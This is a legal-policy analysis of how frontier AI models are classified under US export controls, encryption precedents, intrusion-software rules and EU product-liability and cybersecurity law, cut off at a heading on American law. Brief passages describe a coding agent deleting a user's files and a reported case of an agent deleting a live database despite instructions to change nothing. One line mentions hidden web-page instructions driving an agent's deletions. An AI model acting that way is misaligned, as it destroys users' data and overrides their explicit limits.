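# Frontier AI as software, cloud infrastructure, dual-use technology or strategic capability: what each legal classification implies

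## What is being classified, and why the label matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It writes text and computer code, answers questions and can work through long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train such models, and most customers use them over the internet. When the models first appeared, no country had a body of law written for them, so governments used existing categories, treating them as ordinary software, a cloud service, a dual-use item (a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, which may need an export licence) or a strategic capability of the state. Lawmakers wrote the rules for each category with other things in mind, and the choice of category determines much about who may use a model and which official can intervene.

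The same AI model can be accurately described in several ways. Suppose a company in California runs one for a group of hospitals in Germany. A patient harmed because the model suggested the wrong dose will see a defective product and ask who pays. The hospitals' managers see a service that can go down. An export-control officer in Washington sees an item, in this case a very large file, and wants to know whether it has left the country and who received it. A defence ministry may notice that the model finds security holes in software faster than its own staff can, and may want that capability before a rival has it.

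### What a rule can attach to

Classification is difficult partly because the word "model" covers several separate things. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the architecture (the design of the network) can run the model. Source code is the human-readable programs that engineers write to train and run the model. Customers usually get hosted access instead of the weights or source code. They use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive individual outputs, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. All of this depends on the chips and data centres that supply computing power, and on a company that owns or rents them.

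A law can attach to any of these, but some are easier to control than others. Weights are a file, and nobody can recall a file once copies are circulating. A central point of *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, is that data, algorithms and models are intangible and easy to share, while computing power is physical and easier to trace. Chips are still an imperfect object of control, because most of them are used for nothing alarming. The brief notes that several US universities have announced holdings of 100 to 300 Nvidia H100 chips for academic research.

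Hosted access is easier to police, since the provider can refuse a customer, keep logs and cut someone off within minutes. Officials can't license outputs one at a time because there are too many, so a rule about outputs is in practice a rule about the provider's filters. The company is the easiest to regulate because it has an address and directors, but duties on it achieve little once thousands of strangers have copied weights it published.

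The four labels usually attach to different items on this list. Software law covers the product as supplied and its maker, while cloud law covers the hosted service and its operator. Dual-use controls can cover weights, source code, technical know-how and chips, each under its own entry. A government that regards a model as a strategic capability tends to focus on the company itself, its staff and its computing power. Several labels can therefore apply at once. In a single week, the Californian company might owe damages to the patient, report an outage to a German regulator, need a licence before it copies the weights to a server abroad, and give its own government early access to the next version. Conflict arises when two labels impose competing requirements on the same item. A safety law might oblige the company to open its weights to an outside tester, while export law treats showing them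 to a foreign tester as an export.

### The four questions

We compare the labels by asking who may access the model under each one, what may cross a border, what safety duties apply, and who oversees those duties. The answers below are defaults, and particular statutes depart from them.

If a model is ordinary software, anyone who accepts the licence terms may use it, and it can cross borders freely unless sanctions or export rules restrict it. Courts and consumer-protection authorities enforce the maker's safety duties, mainly after something has gone wrong. If the model is a cloud service, paying customers at home and abroad may use it, although some countries dictate where the data is stored. The provider must keep the service secure and running, and report incidents. Cybersecurity agencies and sector regulators, such as bank supervisors, oversee these duties, which depend little on what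 the model can do.

Dual-use control regulates exports, so access depends on a person's nationality, location and purpose. The licensing agency can attach security conditions to a licence, but the regime imposes no general duty to test a model or make it safe. A dangerous model that stays in the country and is used only by citizens therefore receives little scrutiny. Where the state treats a model as a strategic capability, the government decides who gets access, and transfer abroad needs its consent. The duties concern secrecy, physical security and testing for the state's own purposes, and defence or intelligence agencies oversee them, often out of public view.

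### How US dual-use control works

American arguments about frontier AI rely heavily on the dual-use label, whose vocabulary is technical. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), the act counts a technology as dual-use if it has civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), while the State Department licenses weapons and the Treasury Department administers sanctions. The EAR also covers purely civilian items, according to the official text reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

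Suppose the Californian company wants to copy its unpublished weights to a server in Frankfurt. It first asks whether the weights are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734* applies that phrase to nearly everything located in the United States, items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods that contain controlled American content or derive from American technology. The weights qualify, so BIS has jurisdiction over them. The company may still not need a licence, because many items subject to the EAR don't require one.

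The Commerce Control List gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Under BIS's *Part 732*, exporters classify their own items but may ask BIS for a classification, which it must then provide. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is designated EAR99. In January 2025 a BIS rule added an entry for the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and stopped enforcing it, but left the text in the regulations. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came only in late 2026. Without their own entry, the weights are EAR99 unless another entry describes them.

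Each listed item's ECCN has one or more reasons for control, which the exporter then checks against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the cell means that the shipment needs a licence. ECCN 6A007, which covers gravity meters, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons, so the same instrument may need a licence for one country but not for its neighbour. Exporters do not need to check the chart for EAR99 items.

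EAR99 items must still pass the remaining checks, which concern the recipient and the purpose and apply to everything subject to the EAR. The company can send its EAR99 weights to an ordinary data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the recipient is a Chinese military-intelligence body. An exporter who needs a licence looks for a licence exception, though exceptions seldom override the prohibitions on recipients and purposes. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and a published review policy often indicates whether BIS is likely to grant it. In January 2026, for instance, the administration moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Miller & Chevalier note.

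BIS says that only a relatively small percentage of the exports under its jurisdiction require a licence application. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces the official procedure on one page, and only one of its four possible endings is a licence application.

When a person in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to the country where the foreign person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. BIS excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this rule. Model weights don't fit clearly into either category of code, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, yet they are not quite a compiled program. The 2025 entry for weights was numbered 4E091, and E is the control list's letter for technology, so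 BIS had put weights in a category to which the deemed-export rule applies.

Hosted access fits even less well. The same rules define a "release" as inspection or conversation that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, and someone who types questions into a chatbot sees neither the weights nor the code. On that reading, a foreign subscriber receives no export unless an answer itself contains controlled technology. However, a US order in June 2026 on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, treated access as an export.

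An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item, whether or not the item is on the control list. Under BIS (2025), a firm may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data-centre operator if it has "knowledge" that the operator will train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who help with such training may also need one. BIS (2024) defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and infers it from wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller cannot escape the requirement by not asking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a further end-use control, which took effect in November 2026 and covers chips in data centres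 that provide "significant" computing power to companies from those countries. Both controls treat the chip as the controlled item and the model as the reason for control.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for specified transactions by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter states which items or activities it covers, how BIS will review applications and how to apply. BIS warns that ignoring a letter carries the same penalties as breaching any other licence requirement. Goods already in transit have to stop until BIS grants a licence. BIS can act quickly this way because it doesn't have to amend the control list first. It sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before that October's rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer complained that the letters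 cover things that appear on no control list and that they treat companies unequally. Unequal treatment would matter particularly in frontier AI, where a few firms sell close substitutes and a letter to one of them doesn't restrict its competitors.

Technology and software fall outside the EAR once published, a deliberate exclusion that is the largest gap in the system. BIS's *Part 734* defines publication as making material available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, will generally qualify, though a licence that forbids passing the weights on might spoil the exemption. Oddly, a company can therefore take its weights out of BIS's jurisdiction by giving them to everybody, adversaries included, while weights kept secret remain within it. BIS does make exceptions,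 and still controls certain encryption software and ready-to-use files for making guns after publication. Americans are also subject to a separate ban on supporting weapons proliferation, even if the material they use falls outside the EAR.

Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that US agencies have imposed few for that reason. The argument is strong for models that anyone can already download, but weaker for closed weights, which companies have commercial reasons to guard anyway. US rules on either kind of model are also limited because they bind only people and items within US jurisdiction. As of 2024, the Centre for Future Generations found no widely accepted multilateral framework that explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use.

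### Training compute

Any rule aimed at frontier models needs a way to pick them out, and drafters have usually started with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model. For ordinary language models there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the learned numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Passing a token through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more.

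A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Training one with a trillion (10^12) parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or almost exactly 10^26. Many large models are not dense. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part count in the formula. If a trillion-parameter model of this kind uses 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 17 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth as many. A legal threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore cover only the dense model, even though both have a trillion parameters.

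*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute thresholds are appealing because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and a regulator can verify it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers get more capability out of the same number of operations, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold.

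California's drafters tried two repairs within a few months of 2024. An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to match one trained at that level in 2024. The final version dropped the second test and instead required that training cost more than $100 million, which has the opposite effect because fewer models qualify as computing gets cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill.

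### Three names for the most advanced models

Lawmakers have not agreed on what to call these models, and the names they use differ in meaning. "Dual-use foundation model" comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* identifies two definitions in the order. One described models that pose serious risks to security, such as by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The other was a numerical threshold, to apply until Commerce wrote its own, and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The label triggered duties to report to the government but, despite the words "dual-use", did not give a model an export control classification number (ECCN) or create a licence requirement.

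The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk." It presumes that a model above 10^25 operations belongs to this category, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. "Frontier model" began as a looser term used by researchers, AI companies and some legislators, and its meaning depends on the statute that uses it.

These differences determine which models each rule covers. A general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the European presumption but would not have met the numerical test in the American order. A specialised biology model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations would have met the American test but is far below the European threshold. In the United States, BIS (2026) has since introduced another term, announcing its November rule on remote access as one about "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers",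 hardware that the export rules call advanced computing items.

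## Encryption and hacking tools: software under export control

US officials had to classify software long before anyone trained a frontier model. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and ordinary internet users depend on it, but it also hides foreign military traffic from American eavesdroppers, so the State Department licensed it as a munition until 1996. That put it in the same legal class as tanks and fighter jets. McCullagh (2003) recalls in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* that under those rules, putting an encryption program online counted as an export and could bring a long prison sentence.

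### From munition to nearly free export

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of civilian encryption products to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, but they did not receive the usual dual-use treatment. Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Executive Order 13026, 1996) set aside the provisions on foreign availability, which ordinarily make officials ask whether buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere. Clinton reasoned that encryption exports could do harm even where foreign equivalents were on sale, and that the facts about foreign supply were too sensitive for a court to examine.

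He also directed Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it conveyed, so it could not count as "technology". The wording was probably meant for the courts, since a federal judge had ruled that April that source code was speech. BIS made the opposite choice for model weights in 2025, when it listed them as technology.

The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) published the detailed rules a month later in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). They required a licence for every destination except Canada, then relaxed that requirement according to key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key and about 1,900 years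 to try every 64-bit key.

Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could leave the special controls after a single review, which might take only seven days. Companies could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998, but only if they committed to building or marketing "recoverable" encryption, which would let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's knowledge. The bureau checked each company's progress every six months. Stronger products without a recovery feature generally needed a licence, and officials considered applications case by case.

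Unlike other software, encryption software could remain under export control after it was published. The rules covered source code on a diskette but not the same code printed in a book, though the bureau reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

This system lasted barely three years. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to send encryption of any key length to private users almost anywhere after a technical review. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of a complete request, the company could ship. Retail products could also go to foreign governments, though other strong encryption for governments still needed a licence. Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits were exempt from the encryption controls once reviewed. The seven states that the US government listed as supporters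 of terrorism remained excluded. That October, a second rule, also called *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), dropped the waiting period and the distinction between governments and private users for the European Union and eight other countries.

The January rule also let programmers post source code without review if they emailed the bureau a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. The bureau added that posting code where anyone could download it would not by itself count as "knowledge" of a prohibited export. Today, published encryption source code is outside the EAR. Since 2021, its author has had to notify BIS and the National Security Agency only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

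Key length is a fairly direct measure of how hard a message is to crack by trying keys, while training compute is a less direct measure of danger. Even so, export limits based on key length became unsustainable once customers everywhere wanted strong encryption and foreign firms could supply it. Clinton had said officials need not consider foreign supply, but by 2000 the bureau was promising to protect American exporters if the European Union liberalized its own encryption trade.

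### Code as speech

Two professors challenged the rules in court. The first, Daniel Bernstein, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to share it with other researchers as a mathematical paper and as source code, and later as instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three, though it dropped that requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

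Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint. He thought the distinction absurd because a hash function could easily become the core of an encryption program. His source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages, left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

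The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, sided with Bernstein, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which American courts accept only with strict safeguards. Fletcher found that the rules lacked these safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on undefined security grounds, the 90-day deadline no longer applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

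The government mainly argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone has compiled it. More importantly, she rejected the idea that speech loses its protection if it has any functional use. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not allow the government to require a licence for speaking.

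Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had treated an unusual use of encryption code as the typical one. He accepted that some academics use the code to communicate, but said most people who obtain it want to encrypt their messages and cannot read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own work, without striking them down for everyone.

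Even the majority's ruling was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," Fletcher wrote, and she gave no opinion on object code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999, when it granted the government's request for a rehearing before a larger panel in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never took place, because the January 2000 rule changed the regulations in dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case returned to Patel, who ruled in July 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue.

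By then the government had promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes the government's lawyer assuring the court that regulators did not want an email every time conference collaborators changed an algorithm. Patel left the constitutional question open and told Bernstein he could return if he faced a concrete threat of enforcement. So the best-known American opinion on code as speech is not binding precedent, even in the states covered by the court that issued it.

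The second challenger, Peter Junger, taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Commerce decided that four of his five programs needed a licence. It also told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code.

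Junger lost at trial, where the judge considered encryption code "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one still stands. But the judges said that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange if the government showed that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm. They sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new regulations, and never decided whether the old ones were lawful.

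It is hard to establish how much the lawsuits contributed to the easing of the rules. McCullagh reports that observers credited them with forcing the government to retreat. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, describes a government strategy of relaxing rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The timing fits, since the White House announced its new policy four months after Fletcher's opinion. But in explaining the change, the bureau also mentioned electronic commerce and privacy, and exporters had been pressing for relief in any case.

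The reasoning in both cases applies better to some parts of an AI system than to others. Training code and research papers resemble what Bernstein wanted to publish. Model weights are harder to defend as speech because people download them mainly to run the model, and neither appeals court ruled on software that only a machine can read. Hosted access is harder still to defend because the customer receives no code, which matters for any speech argument against the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

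### "Intrusion software" and the defenders it caught

Governments next tried to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 of them in 2015, that agree by consensus on common lists of weapons and dual-use items. Each government then puts changes to the lists into its own law. In 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software". They were targeting the spyware that companies sell to governments, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

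The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives a two-part definition of intrusion software. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. Second, it must either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. The control covered the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

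Defenders do many of the same things. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes a short program to prove it. The program gets past the router's protections and makes the router run instructions supplied from outside, so it meets both parts of the definition. Under the rule BIS proposed in May 2015, sending the unpublished details to the German company could have required a licence, because BIS counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Publishing the details would not have required one, even though criminals could then read them, because published technology falls outside the EAR.

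BIS acknowledged that the proposal covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weak points. The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would normally have refused licences for items that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. A security firm would also have had to consider its foreign employees in the United States, because of the deemed-export rule.

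ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* describes companies' objections to the breadth of the controls and the loss of existing exceptions. Privacy International, which campaigns against government spyware, also found no strong and clear protection for security research in the draft. BIS had asked in its notice whether the rule would harm such research, and conceded that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS".

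BIS dropped the proposal, and American negotiators returned to Wassenaar to ask for narrower terms. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or cyber incident response. They also substituted "command and control" for the broad references to operating and communicating with intrusion software. The eventual American rule uses the same wording (Crowell & Moring, 2022). The exemptions depend on why someone shares the information and with whom. The Texan can now send the same file to the router's maker without a licence, but might need one to sell it to a spyware company.

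BIS published its new rule in October 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced a delay in January, and the rule took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which covers most destinations. An exporter cannot use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the tool against a system without the owner's permission. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* (2021) notes that ACE also excludes users in certain countries.

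Many hacking tools contain encryption, so exporters might have used the encryption exception to avoid these limits. BIS prevented this in May 2022 by adding a matching restriction on malicious use to the exception, according to Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*.

Lawyers doubted that the exception was as generous as BIS suggested. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says it depends so much on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. Unlike a large security firm, a lone researcher probably can't pay someone to work through those facts.

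### The four questions at each stage

| Stage | Who may have access | What may cross a border | Safety duties | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption as a munition, to 1996 | Americans at home; foreigners mostly under licence | Little without a licence | None | State Department |
| Encryption as a dual-use item, 1996–2000 | Americans at home; foreigners depending on key length and key recovery | 40-bit mass-market programs after review; 56-bit products with a recovery plan; printed source code | None | Commerce, with other departments reviewing licence applications |
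| Encryption after January 2000 | Most private users outside embargoed states | Any key length after review; published source code on notice | None | Commerce |
| Hacking tools under the 2015 proposal (never in force) | Americans at home; most foreigners only under licence | Exports to Canada; published technology | None | BIS |
| Hacking tools since March 2022 | Most users abroad, with exclusions by country and purpose | Most tools under ACE; technology for disclosure and incident response | None, though exporters must heed signs of malicious use | BIS |

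Key recovery was the only design feature that officials demanded at any of these stages, and it would have given outsiders a way to read private messages.

### What carries over to AI models

Published weights are as easy to copy as Snuffle was, so a licence requirement mainly restrains people who choose to comply. Foreign availability is also a problem, as it was for encryption, because controls on American models give customers abroad a reason to choose Chinese ones. The encryption rules suggest that exporters will keep raising this problem even if a government's regulations exclude it from consideration.

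The dispute over intrusion software is the closer precedent for models that are good at finding security flaws. An attacker and a defender may ask such a model for the same working demonstration of a flaw, so a rule based only on capability will restrict both. The Wassenaar members took four years to write exemptions based on purpose and recipient, and drafters of AI rules could start from those exemptions.

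Frontier models are much more expensive to produce than encryption software. A graduate student wrote Snuffle, and any competent programmer abroad could have written something like it, so export controls could only briefly delay the spread of encryption. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million and requires large numbers of advanced chips. Because few organisations can produce a substitute, controls on unpublished weights are more likely to work, at least until someone steals the weights or a competitor catches up.

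Hosted access makes an even larger difference. An encryption exporter lost control of a program after handing it over, so regulators had to decide beforehand whether to allow the export. The provider of a hosted model can still cut off a customer who signed up to test their own company's network and then starts attacking a hospital's.

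## Software as a product: liability and security duties

Export controls cover software that leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but governments have asked much less of software sold at home. Regulators approve some products in advance, such as medical devices and aircraft controls, but makers can generally release software without official review, and courts deal with any harm afterwards. Licence terms usually offer the software "as is", exclude lost data and lost profits, and cap any remaining claim at about what the customer paid over the past year. A frontier model that a government classes as ordinary software is treated the same way.

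Suppose a freelance web designer in Hamburg pays a Californian company €20 a month for a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write code and run commands on her computer. She asks it to delete some old test files. It deletes the wrong folder, which held ten years of family photographs and the order database of a shop whose website she maintains. The shop can't take orders for four days. Under typical licence terms, she could claim at most €240, a year's fees. A similar incident happened in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted an American customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing.

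### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, overrides the licence terms for some of her losses. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new product, even if the maker delivers it as an update. A model released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if an upgrade substantially modified it.

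Lawyers had long argued over whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new directive names software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state that this applies whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud, so offering only hosted access does not exempt a provider. They also state that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

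Information, however, is not a product, and the recitals treat "the mere source code of software" as information. European law therefore separates code that people read from code that machines run, as the American judges did in the encryption cases. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A model provider might argue that a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is also information. The patient would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer. The patient seems to have the better argument, since the recitals also hold a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour.

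Liability under the Directive is strict, so the designer doesn't have to show that the company was careless. She must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and any ability to learn after sale. A warning that the model makes mistakes won't protect the company by itself. But nobody yet knows how many mistakes the public is entitled to expect from a language model, and the answer may decide more cases than the rule on fault.

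Only people can claim under the Directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction of data, unless the owner uses the data even partly for work. The designer can claim the cost of recovering her photographs, unless she has a free backup. The company can't rely on its €240 cap, because the Directive bans both contractual limits on liability and ceilings set by states.

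The shop gets nothing for its order database, because the data is professional, or for its four days of lost sales, because financial loss alone does not trigger liability. People use coding agents mostly for work, so the Directive does not cover much of the damage these agents are likely to do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly notes that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer, and that the Directive would not shift them because it covers harm to people rather than lost money.

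### Proving the defect

The designer can't see inside the model, and the company holds the logs. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and may require an explanation she can follow. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, describes this as a significant change in countries that traditionally gave claimants little access to an opponent's files.

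A court will presume the agent defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Deleting the wrong folder looks like an obvious malfunction. If the designer establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court will also presume that the defect caused the damage.

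Another presumption applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

It can also defend itself by showing that the designer was partly at fault, perhaps because she approved the command without reading it. It can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a flaw in the agent. Manufacturers normally aren't liable for a defect that arose after sale, unless it comes from software still under their control or from a missing security update. A hosted model stays under its provider's control for as long as it runs, so the provider can still be liable for defects that arise after sale.

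Frontier developers will probably care most about the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was on the market or under the manufacturer's control. Developers often find out what a model can do only after release, so they might use the defence whenever a model behaves unexpectedly. It would be weak in the designer's case, because the industry knows that coding agents sometimes delete things. States may also remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany will keep it for most products, so a developer could be liable for an undiscoverable flaw in Finland but not in Germany.

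### Open-source models

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a small model on a public website is not liable under it. A company that builds that model into a product and sells it is liable for the model's defects.

Large open-weight models fit the exemption less clearly. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute, but many open-weight developers publish neither their training code nor their data, and some restrict use. A large company may also give weights away to attract customers to its paid services. Under the recitals, posting software on an open repository is not commercial supply "unless that occurs in the course of a commercial activity", which leaves courts to decide whether such a release is commercial.

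### How many states are ready

With days to go before the deadline, many member states are behind schedule. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, out of 27. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag, the German parliament, was due to vote on its bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that it passed. The German rules start on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The group now has at least four states, and probably more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also close. But Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December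 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The delay affects claims because a directive does not normally give a person rights against a private company until national law implements it. If the designer lived in Vienna, she would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might also sue the Austrian state for implementing the Directive late.

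### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay if a missing security update causes covered damage, but the duty to supply updates comes from a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. The Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or a network. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of their software components, test them regularly and fix flaws without delay. They must also give researchers an address for reporting problems and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. National market-surveillance authorities enforce the Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

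The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, even for products already on sale, and most of its other requirements start on 11 December 2027. The Act applies directly because it is an EU regulation, but member states still have to organise enforcement. Germany's bill to do so cleared committee only in October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

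| What has happened | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| A severe incident affects the product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the coding agent deleted the folder by mistake, the company probably has nothing to report, because nobody attacked anything. If hidden instructions in a malicious web page made the agent delete it, the 24 hours would start when the company learned of the attack. The Act itself gives the designer no compensation, but a breach of its security requirements could help her prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

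A purely hosted model may fall outside the Act, which covers products. The Act covers remote computing only if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. A smart thermostat's cloud service qualifies, but a website that customers open in an ordinary browser generally doesn't, because it supports no separate product.

An AI company's duties therefore depend a lot on how the customer reaches the model. The Hamburg designer installed the agent on her computer, so the agent is a product. If the company that makes the agent also built the model running on its servers, the model counts as part of that product, because the agent is useless without it. If the company rents the model from another developer, or the customer uses the model in a browser, the product rules probably don't cover the model. The vulnerability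 might be identical in all three cases. EU cybersecurity rules for cloud operators fill part of this gap, but they concern the security of the service more than the design of the model.

### American law after *Garcia*

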